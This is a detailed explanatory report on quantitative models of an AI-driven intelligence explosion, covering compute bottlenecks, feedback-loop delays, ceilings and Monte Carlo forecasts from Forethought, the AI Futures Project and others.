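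Based on conversations with AI researchers, Davidson also considers a limit below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He therefore puts σ between 0.83 and 1, and says that values in this range make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But by the formula, the choice of σ already matters at 1,000 times the labour, where the speed-up is 10 for σ = 0.83 and 32 for σ = 1. At 100,000 times the labour, the speed-ups are 20 and 316.

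Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to the formula itself. Compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while human research labour had grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If σ were well below 1, the shortage of researchers should have made extra compute nearly useless, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper. Davidson accepted this as a strong argument against the simple model. The argument is weaker against the frontier-experiments model, in which companies must spend more and more on compute to keep the number of large experiments constant.

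Greenblatt's other challenge applies to both versions. It concerns a hypothetical company that has OpenAI's computers, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. Greenblatt thinks this company might progress about ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, it would be odd for the benefits of better researchers to stop at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. A sceptic can answer that the slow company would have more compute than it could use, while real researchers keep asking for more. Davidson thought this answer possible but not very plausible.

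He put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, where an explosion means a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. This range is a personal judgement, and neither Whitfill and Wu's data nor the manufacturing studies can narrow it much.

### Replacing the argument with experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already got most of what they can from theory and existing data. They propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much each researcher improves the software. If those with small budgets do nearly as well as those with large ones, compute is a weak bottleneck. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data. They don't expect experiments to settle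 everything, partly because a test at the frontier needs enough compute for a frontier training run.

Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising labour as well as compute, and were still asking AI companies to do so in September 2026. They suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. It would be cheaper still to have managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

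Doubling labour is too small a change to estimate σ from, however. With equal weights, it raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if σ is 1, and by 47% if σ is 2.58. No manager could estimate progress precisely enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times the labour, effort would rise 2-fold, 10-fold or about 35-fold for the same values of σ. AI agents make such large changes affordable, and several tests in 2026 used them, though none estimated σ.

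*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had AI research agents repeat eight research projects, three times each, on eight Nvidia H100 chips instead of weaker A6000s. Their average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper concludes that poor experiment design was the limiting factor. This suggests that more compute helps little if a researcher uses it badly, but it is weak evidence about better researchers. The automated reviewers also scored AI-written papers more generously than people did.

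Extra thinking also had limited benefits. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested agents that improve other models. Agents that learned from experience used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the standard version. On an easier mathematics test, they made about 90% of their gains in the first half of their token budget. On the hardest test, using 14 million more tokens led to one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agents mostly refined their initial strategy, so poor judgement may explain this plateau as much as scarce compute does.

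METR (2026) measured costs by having agents speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, even though training the model took less than two minutes. If the agents had been minimising costs, those shares would equal compute's weight in the production function, but METR thinks the agents ran many unnecessary experiments. People became more cost-effective than the agents at budgets between $0 and $3,000, depending on the agent's model.

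*ComputeWise* (2026) found that agents spent 52% of their time on a simulated chip doing necessary work, 22% doing unnecessary work and 26% waiting. Eliminating the unnecessary work and the waiting would nearly double the useful work done on the same hardware. The typical gain would be smaller, because the study kept only tasks on which waste persisted.

The best evidence that AI can choose better experiments comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). AI models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight AI research tasks, and the same coding agent carried out everyone's instructions. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert on each task to reach the same result, a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier had doubled about every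 three months since December 2025.

In the production function, a multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as 2.3 times the research compute, so it raises the limit 2.3-fold. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months, it would grow 16-fold a year, far faster than the supply of chips. But much of the recent increase came from models catching up with human experts, which adds little for a company that already employs such experts. Final scores, regardless of the compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

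Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace compute. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, at 53% higher total cost, but the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, so that models had to judge their own progress, the multipliers fell by roughly half.

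Every TasteVal task was quick to score and needed only one chip. That makes the results encouraging for Davidson's argument about better experiments, but they can't show whether the winning ideas would also work in the largest training runs, which are the bottleneck in the frontier-experiments model.

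## Allowing for delays and physical limits

The growth equation assumes that an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a developer has to train a new model or wait for new chips before AI researchers become more capable or more numerous. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) adds this delay to the mathematics. Growth can then still accelerate, but it reaches infinity only if the delay shrinks towards zero.

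### Generation time

Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In an epidemic, it can mean the average time between one infection and the infections it causes. A smooth curve describes growth well enough when the generation time is very short. For example, if a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second. The steps in AI development, however, can last months or years.

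If every loop takes one year and adds A² to A, then A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million at the end of the first five years. Under the corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one year. With loops of fixed length, A is finite at every date, because only finitely many loops fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

A model can be unrealistic even if it never reaches infinity. In the earlier model of 30,000 AI copies on a fixed budget, with no rise in difficulty, computation becomes infinitely cheap after 1.67 years. If the copies can move to cheaper computers only once a year, computation is instead 142 times cheaper after three years and about 10^39 times cheaper after four.

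Loops can also get shorter as AI improves. Let T₁, T₂ and so on be the lengths of successive loops, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂ and so on what each adds to A. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite sum.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The proof has three cases. If the loop times add up to infinity, only finitely many loops finish by any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, A never rises above that total. If the loop times have a finite sum and the gains do not, infinitely many loops finish by some finite date, and A exceeds every level by then.

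Growth is not singular if loop times shrink too slowly, however large the gains. Loop times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, add up to infinity, so growth is not singular even in Ord's example where each loop multiplies A by 2^A. It does become singular with loop times of 1/n^1.01, where n is the number of the loop, even if the gains are only 1/n.

The non-singular process would be far more dramatic to live through. In it, A grows from 1 to a 620-digit number in about two years. In the singular process, A has only reached about 11 after ten years, and the infinity is a century away. Modellers can use Ord's theorem to check whether a model still reaches infinity in finite time with a realistic delay, but they still have to calculate how much growth happens within the years that matter.

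### Explosive growth without an infinity

One of the growth laws that Moravec tried was faster than any exponential but stayed finite at every date. Ord's simplest version is

dA/dt = A log A

and its solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t. Starting from 10, A passes 500 after one unit of time, 20 million after two and 10^20 after three.

Ord thinks such a law could arise for much the same reason that Kurzweil gave for networks, if each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. He concedes that this case is narrow, because a little crowding or a small rise in difficulty would change the result. It is much less narrow with a fixed generation time, when every rule in which doubling A more than doubles the gain per loop produces growth that is explosive but never singular. Ord therefore treats such growth as the default and singular growth as a special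 case.

A falling doubling time is therefore not evidence that A will become infinite at some date. If monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30% and keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, A follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It grows about 1,300-fold in the first year but is finite at every date. The doubling time depends on both how long a loop takes and how much it adds, so it can fall to zero while the loop time stays the same. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training by trial and error.

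### A minimum loop time

In Hall's step-by-step retelling of Solomonoff's model, each loop doubles the speed of research. If the first loop takes 2 years, the next loops take 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and research speed becomes infinite after 4 years.

Now suppose no loop can take less than three months. The first four loops are unchanged, so nobody could detect the limit from the pace of progress for the first 3.75 years. After that, research speed grows exponentially, doubling every three months, or sixteenfold a year. The table gives research speed as a multiple of its starting value.

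| Shortest possible loop | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years | After 6 years | Eventual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4 | infinite | – | – | – |
| 1 month | 4 | 64 | 262,000 | 1.1 billion | 4,096-fold |
| 3 months | 4 | 32 | 512 | 8,192 | 16-fold |
| 1 year | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 2-fold |

Growth becomes exponential here because each loop multiplies speed by the same factor. If each loop added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear, and if the factor kept rising, growth would stay explosive.

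Ord considers a minimum loop time particularly likely. He describes a plausible explosion that starts with exponential growth at the pace of human research. Growth accelerates as AI takes over the work and shortens the loops, then settles into a much faster exponential when the loops can't get any shorter. Finally it levels off as AI approaches a ceiling.

### How long real loops take

AI development contains many loops of very different lengths. The times below come from Ord and from Forethought's comparison of software, chip technology and chip production, and describe the loops before AI has shortened them much.

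| What improves | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| Prompts and the tools around a model | Seconds to a day |
| Fine-tuning of an existing model | Much less than a full training run |
| A new model trained from scratch | About 3 months |
| Chip design | Weeks to the first chips, about a year to match the existing stock |
| Manufacturing technology in existing factories | Many months |
| Number of chip factories | Years |
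| A successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines | Decades |

The estimate that it would take a year to match the existing stock of chips is based on Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had been doubling about every 12 months. Epoch AI has since measured 3.3-fold yearly growth in total AI computing power, and at that rate matching the stock would take about seven months.

A model that used the shortest loop for all AI progress would give unrealistically fast growth. An AI system can rewrite its own prompts within seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying AI model stays the same. Forethought cites an estimate that selected improvements made after initial training were equivalent to using 5 to 30 times as much training compute. That is between two and five doublings, so even if each took a day, these gains would run out within a week.

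Modelling all progress at the pace of the slowest loop would be too pessimistic, because chip designers can make progress without new materials and AI developers can make progress without new chips. Improvements from the fast loops may also shorten the slow ones, for example by helping engineers build factories faster.

How far the slow loops could shrink is very uncertain. Forethought cites fruit flies as evidence that physical things can multiply quickly. A fly becomes an adult in about seven days and a female can lay 100 eggs a day, so under ideal conditions a pair could become 202 flies in eight days. Forethought concludes that effective compute could conceivably double every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace. The comparison is weak evidence about factories because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. On the other hand, evolution may not have found the fastest possible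 way to reproduce.

### Retraining from scratch

A full training run takes three months. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration of software progress without stopping it.

Better training software lets a developer train either a more capable model at the same cost or an equally capable model in less time. Davidson's central guess is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, the developer also has to halve the training time, which requires a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters much more in extreme scenarios. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise be enough to double the pace, retraining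 raises the requirement to two.

Davidson's spreadsheet model gave longer delays. It starts when AI does all the research and software efficiency is doubling every month, about ten times as fast as in 2025. The last three columns show the months until software efficiency reaches infinity:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | Training runs start at 30 days | Training runs start at 100 days |
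|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson attributes the difference to timing. The spreadsheet has 100-day runs when software progress is already very fast, whereas the simple calculation assumes that developers shortened their runs before that point. Another cause is that the spreadsheet gives half the compute to retraining. Halving the compute for research could by itself account for much of the delay, especially with 30-day runs.

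The finding also depends on developers continuing to shorten their training runs. Davidson writes that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't split training across enough chips. Ord's theorem implies that any minimum training time also rules out an infinity, unless AI can improve without limit by methods that need no retraining.

A minimum training time might not matter in practice, however. If training time halves with every six doublings of software, going from 90 days to one day takes 39 doublings, a gain of about 500 billion-fold. Software may not be able to improve more than that. A minimum of one week would start to matter sooner, after 22 doublings, or a gain of 4.5 million-fold.

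### How a ceiling turns growth into an S-curve

A modeller can add a ceiling by subtracting a term that is tiny at first and grows until it cancels the improvement. For exponential growth towards a ceiling K, this gives the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

When A is far below K, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The growth rate has halved by the time A reaches half of K, and it approaches zero near K, so the curve is S-shaped.

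The same bracket works for explosive growth:

dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K)

A ceiling of K = 1,000 keeps A finite, but its rise is still nearly as sudden. The earlier m = 2 curve, which has no ceiling, starts at 1 and reaches infinity after 2.16 years. With the ceiling added, A climbs from 100 to 500 in eight days and passes 500 four days after it would otherwise have become infinite. Exponential growth with the same ceiling and initial rate takes about 15 years to reach 500.

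*From AGI to ASI* treats the point at which such a slowdown would begin in AI research as unknown. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Ord lists several ceilings that AI could reach much earlier, such as the limits of silicon chips, of neural networks or of the available training data. A system might also become too large and complex to improve further. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels, and a forecaster can't assume AI will keep improving until it is close to perfect.

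### How much room is left

In their Forethought paper on the speed and size of a software explosion, Davidson and Houlden also estimated the limit on software improvement. They assumed that training an AI system able to fully automate AI research would take 10^28 operations. A human brain performs an estimated 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, so the AI would learn about 10,000 times less efficiently. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

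They then asked how far learning could improve beyond the human brain:

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More training data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
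| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct sharing of information between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The largest gain comes from a rule that language models should be trained on about 20 pieces of text per adjustable parameter. A brain has around 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it processes one a second. If the same rule applied to brains, they would be severely undertrained.

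Multiplying the gains gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains might overlap. Adding the gap between AI and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16. For comparison, Gundlach and colleagues' total for algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 is 3.5 orders of magnitude.

Many of these ranges are guesses. No known physical law limits better learning algorithms to a 30-fold gain rather than a 3-million-fold one. Davidson and Houlden say their figures involve a fair amount of guesswork and that some gains could exceed their upper estimates. The range is still useful for checking how sensitive a model's results are to its assumed ceiling, but it can't rule out a much larger or smaller explosion.

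The estimate is also about how much more capable an AI could become with the same training compute, so converting all of it into extra copies of the original system would be wrong. There may be much less room to reduce the compute needed for a fixed level of ability, since no software could make a pocket calculator do the work of a human expert.

Acceleration can end long before software reaches its ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume that the returns ratio r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at their central estimate of 1.2, it drops to 1 and acceleration ends one sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in doublings. If r starts at 3.6, the top of their range, acceleration ends 72% of the way there. They acknowledge that r could instead stay high until software is within a factor of ten of its limit, or fall much sooner.

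Hardware limits have a firmer basis in physics. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) cites an estimate that today's type of chip could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is more distant and allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per operation, a chip could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 in 2025. That leaves room for efficiency to improve by 6.5 orders of magnitude, and reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.

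The energy supply also limits chip production. Forethought estimated that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could expand the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases could give AI about 300,000 times as much energy. Capturing all of the sun's output would allow a further billionfold increase.

The near limit matters most for the model with a fixed budget. If the price of computation fell only 200-fold, matching the gain in energy efficiency, the number of AI copies would rise from 30,000 and level off at 6 million. Reaching that level would take 13 years if performance per dollar kept improving at the recent rate of 49% a year, without any acceleration.

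### Delays that postpone growth and delays that reshape it

The effect of a delay depends on whether it shrinks along with the rest of the loop. Consider again the loops of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on:

| Delay | Loop times in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, … | Infinity at year 4 |
| One pause of six months | The same, plus the pause | Infinity at year 4.5 |
| Every loop takes 50% longer | 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375, … | Infinity at year 6 |
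| Three extra months in every loop | 2.25, 1.25, 0.75, 0.5, … | Never infinite, approaches 16-fold a year |

A single pause, or a slowdown proportional to the length of each loop, only postpones the growth. A fixed wait in every loop changes the long-run curve, because it takes up a larger share of each loop as the loops get shorter. A three-month wait, for example, hardly matters when the loop takes two years, but it would matter much more if the rest of the loop took only a month. Retraining only postpones the growth as long as developers can keep shortening their training runs, and becomes a fixed wait once they can't. A safety review that always took three months would be a fixed wait from the start. Davidson and Houlden leave out such human steps by assuming that nobody pauses to understand or check the new systems.

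A shortage of good training data could have either effect. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, developers now get much of their high-quality data from people, and AI that surpasses people will have to make better data from scratch. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion without stopping it, and argues that training by trial and error already produces some superhuman data. Forethought's conclusion is plausible for data that an AI can generate faster as it improves, but data from physical experiments could set a minimum loop time.

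The effect of a minimum loop time depends on how many doublings are left before the ceiling. Forethought's central estimate for software is 12 orders of magnitude, or about 40 doublings. With no minimum, the loops in the table complete these just before year 4. A one-day minimum delays this by about a month, while a three-month minimum delays it until nearly year 13.

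## Running complete models and reading their results

A complete model combines the feedback, the difficulty of finding ideas, the compute constraint, the delays and the ceiling. Each run needs one value for every input, but most of these inputs are uncertain by a factor of two or more. Modellers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the same equations thousands of times with different values and counting how often each outcome occurs.

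### From input ranges to a result

1. Fix the starting values, such as the current doubling time of software efficiency.
2. Give each uncertain input a range, and decide how likely each part of the range is.
3. Draw one value for each input. If two inputs depend on the same underlying fact, draw them together.
4. Step the equations forward until the run reaches a ceiling, a blow-up or a chosen date.
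5. Record whether growth slowed, held steady or accelerated, and how much progress fitted into a year.
6. Repeat, and report the share of runs with each outcome.

Forecasters often use a log-uniform distribution for step 2, which makes a value between 1 and 2 as likely as one between 2 and 4. For step 4, it helps to advance one doubling at a time instead of one month at a time, because when growth is explosive, a fixed one-month step can jump past the date at which the curve should reach infinity.

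In step 5, the modeller has to choose which values of the returns ratio r count as steady growth, because growth is exactly exponential only when r is exactly 1, which a random draw never gives. If r is drawn log-uniformly between 0.4 and 3.6, the range that Davidson and Houlden use, and values between 0.9 and 1.1 count as steady, growth initially slows in 37% of runs, holds steady in 9% and accelerates in 54%. These shares describe only the start of each run, because a ceiling eventually slows growth in all of them.

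Extra runs reduce the sampling error in the shares but don't correct errors that come from the model's assumptions. With 1,000 runs, a share of 57% has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is much smaller than the effect of choosing a different range for r.

### Davidson and Houlden: better software on fixed computers

The Forethought model by Davidson and Houlden starts on the day a company fully automates its AI research. They define this as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. The company gets no new computers after that day. AI labour grows in proportion to software. Labour and fixed compute combine to produce research, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, and research improves software with diminishing returns.

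These equations reduce to a rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(q(1/r − 1))

Here r is the returns ratio for labour alone. The exponent q, which the paper calls p, is the crowding exponent λ times labour's weight in research. If q is 0.3, doubling the AI workforce makes progress 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as fast. r falls by a fixed amount after every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

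| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress on the first day | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns ratio r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent q | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden set the initial speed-up at 8, based on several rough estimates. Five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, software would have to improve 10 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, the result was 28. A calculation from the model's own formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose the lower value of 8 to be conservative, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some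 of the easy improvements.

At least three years of AI progress happened within one year in 57% of the simulations, and within four months in 41%. At least ten years of progress happened within one year in 18%. A "year of progress" means a year of overall progress at the recent pace, from software and hardware together, so three years of progress require six years' worth of software improvement.

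Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year could be 10 times as fast as before but won't be 30 times as fast without a new paradigm. The upper limit follows from their inputs, which put the ceiling at most 16 years of progress away, so no run can contain more than that. They acknowledge that 30 years of progress would need about 30 orders of magnitude of further efficiency gains.

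They also tried a version in which AI gradually speeds up research over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, which they presume is mainly because this version starts with a higher r and a more distant ceiling. Adding the time to retrain models hardly changed the results, possibly because their retraining rule weakens both the acceleration and the later slowdown, and these effects nearly cancel.

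### The same model by hand

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software was recently doubling every three months, counting better abilities as if they were extra copies. A year of software progress is therefore four doublings, and a year of overall progress is eight. That puts the ceiling 48, 88 or 128 doublings away.

With the middle inputs, the first doubling takes 3/8 of a month, or 11.4 days. The exponent in the rule is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, and 2^−0.05 is 0.966, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days. Then r falls by 1.2/88, to 1.186, and the calculation repeats. In the table, q stays at 0.3 while the other three inputs change together.

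| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 46 days | 11.4 days | 2.9 days |
| Second doubling | 62 days | 11.0 days | 2.5 days |
| Third doubling | 86 days | 10.7 days | 2.1 days |
| Fourth doubling | 120 days | 10.3 days | 1.8 days |
| Doublings in the first year | 4.3 | 35.5 | 127 |
| Years of AI progress in the first year | 0.5 | 4.4 | 15.9 |

In the low run, fully automating AI research barely increases software progress over the year. Software doubles 4.3 times, compared with four times a year before automation, and by the end of the year it is improving more slowly than it did with human researchers.

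The middle run accelerates for less than five months. Then r drops below 1 and the doublings get longer, until one takes 17 days at the end of the year. The high run comes within a few doublings of its ceiling in about three weeks. At its fastest, software doubles every 13 seconds, which is physically impossible if an improvement needs even a short training run. A modeller who gets a number like this should add a minimum loop time before using the result.

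Changing one input at a time, from the middle run's 4.4 years, shows which of them matter:

| Input changed | Years of progress at its low value | At its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Returns ratio r | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Initial speed-up | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Distance to the ceiling | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Exponent q | 4.3 | 4.5 |

With r at 3.6, the run reaches the ceiling in about eight months, so a more distant ceiling would change the result a great deal. The effect of q is also small only in the middle run, where r is close to 1. In the low run, raising q from 0.15 to 0.6 cuts the first year's doublings from 5.4 to 3.2. A high q makes runs accelerate or slow down faster, so whether it is optimistic or pessimistic depends on r.

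### The AI Futures Model: from today's systems to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with current AI systems and also estimates when automation will arrive. It has three stages:

- **Coding.** The model extrapolates METR's time horizon for coding tasks as training compute and software improve. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff.
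- **Research taste.** This is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The stage ends when AI matches the company's best human researcher and can do all of its AI research.
- **Self-improvement.** AI continues to improve its own research until it nears the limits of intelligence or runs short of compute.

Faster coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but compute limits how many it can run. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable. The resulting research improves software, but more slowly as ideas get harder to find. Unlike the company in Davidson and Houlden's model, this one keeps acquiring computers.

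The results depend heavily on whether better taste alone can sustain acceleration after coding speed stops mattering. In the middle case it can't, because each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. But successive doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% of simulations each takes less than 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months when each takes 0.7 times as long as the last, and 45 months when each takes 1.2 times as long.

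With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, the median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030. The chance of reaching superintelligence after that was 26% within one year and 43% within three.

The December 2025 model also corrected the one behind *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very rapid AI progress. The median date for a slightly more demanding coding milestone moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much early AI speeds up research. The old model had left out diminishing returns, and a bug had exaggerated the speed-up from AI systems that could do only part of the work. Lower forecasts of compute and staff added about a year, accounting for experiment compute added another, and revised parameter estimates made up the rest. The team says these modelling improvements changed its views more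 than new evidence about AI did.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model's complexity. The model has 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's alternative. One of the 33 controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it can move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, found a smaller but still large effect with his own settings. Replacing accelerating growth in the time horizon with exponential growth delayed the milestone by five years, to 2034.

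The forecasts then moved earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the date, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. The speed-up method has a simple version that anyone can check. Kokotajlo assumes that:

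- AI currently makes programmers 2 times as fast;
- the gain above 1 doubles every five months;
- an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20.

The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and so happens in about May 2028. If the current speed-up is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it takes 44 months. If the current speed-up is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, it takes 13 months.

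All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three by judgement. The team admits that it may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed its views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple version before he set his inputs. The August update began to simulate training runs explicitly, which made the later stages somewhat slower.

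### Joining software, hardware and the economy

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek drop the assumption that computing hardware is fixed. Their model links software, hardware and the rest of the economy in a network. Research in each sector has its own diminishing returns, and progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback loop.

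In a network of technologies, a table of elasticities replaces the single sum. Each entry measures how strongly one technology speeds up progress in itself or in another. Under Cunningham and colleagues' general test, growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself, is above 1.

In an invented example, a 1% improvement in software speeds up further software progress by 0.5%, and the same holds for hardware. Neither would accelerate alone. Now suppose that 1% better hardware also speeds up software progress by 0.4%, and 1% better software speeds up hardware progress by 0.9%. The eigenvalue is 0.5 + √(0.4 × 0.9) = 1.1, so they accelerate together. If both cross-effects were 0.4, the eigenvalue would be 0.9, and growth would slow down.

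In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate just 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth then reaches infinity within six years. They assume this level of automation and don't assign the result a probability, so it isn't comparable with Davidson and Houlden's 57%. The result is best read as evidence that a little automation outside software can matter a lot, because it strengthens loops that would otherwise depend on people.

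The paper finds that its result holds even if there are tasks AI can't do, as long as AI automates new tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli's capability condition also depends mainly on that speed, and there is still little evidence about how quickly AI learns new research tasks.

### Testing the condition on today's AI

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, their September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues get their 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration by multiplying three numbers:

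1. **Returns to research**, the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. They take threefold yearly growth for both, so this is 1.
2. **The gain in research effort per point** on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is unknown.
3. **The gain in capability from better software**, about 6.5 index points for each unit of its natural logarithm, or 15 points for a tenfold improvement.

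The product has to exceed 1, so the unknown, the gain in researchers' productivity per point, must be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Opus 4.7 and 16 points above the model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. If AI made no difference to researchers' productivity then and makes them 4 times as productive now, the gain is 9% per point.

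The conclusion that AI is below the threshold depends on how fast software is assumed to improve. If it improves tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, the returns are 2.1 instead of 1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. But the fourfold gain behind that estimate comes from Anthropic's staff and is very likely too high. A twofold gain would give only about 4% per point, below either threshold. Because the gain per point is rising, Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

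This finding is consistent with Davidson and Houlden's simulations, which begin only after AI has taken over all the research. But the two papers disagree about what a company at that stage could achieve without adding computers. Davidson and Houlden assume that better software keeps improving AI as it has in the past. An appendix to the September paper gives an extreme alternative, in which capability equals compute multiplied by either software quality or compute, whichever is smaller. If compute is 100, raising software quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further, even to a million, adds nothing unless the company buys more computers.

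Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support a weaker form of this claim, since the largest gains depended on scale. But developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of compute, they could look for other kinds of methods.

Cunningham and colleagues are also more cautious about how AI ability turns into research. They don't think anyone knows the right formula, and would rather measure the effect of AI ability on research directly. They separate the narrow abilities that help to optimise AI software from the broad ones that affect the economy. Software efficiency could then accelerate while most of the economy does not.

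Their calibration leaves out the economic loops in the network model because these are slower. A loop in which AI revenue pays for more chips, which in turn lead to better AI, can in principle accelerate without any improvement in software, but it depends on factories, investors and permission to build. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

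### Where the models part

| | Davidson and Houlden | AI Futures Project | Davidson and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | AI does all AI research | Today's AI | AI does all software research and 5% of other work | Today's AI |
| Computing power | Fixed | Grows, more slowly in later years | Improves through hardware research | Fixed in the test for acceleration |
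| How AI ability enters | As extra copies | As coding and research taste | As the share of tasks automated | As points on a capability index |
| Wider economy | Left out | Left out | Included | In the theory, but not in the calibration |
| Upper limit | 6 to 16 years of progress | Limits of intelligence | None in the six-year result | None, but acceleration may be temporary |
| Form of the answer | Probabilities | Probabilities and dates | One scenario | A threshold |
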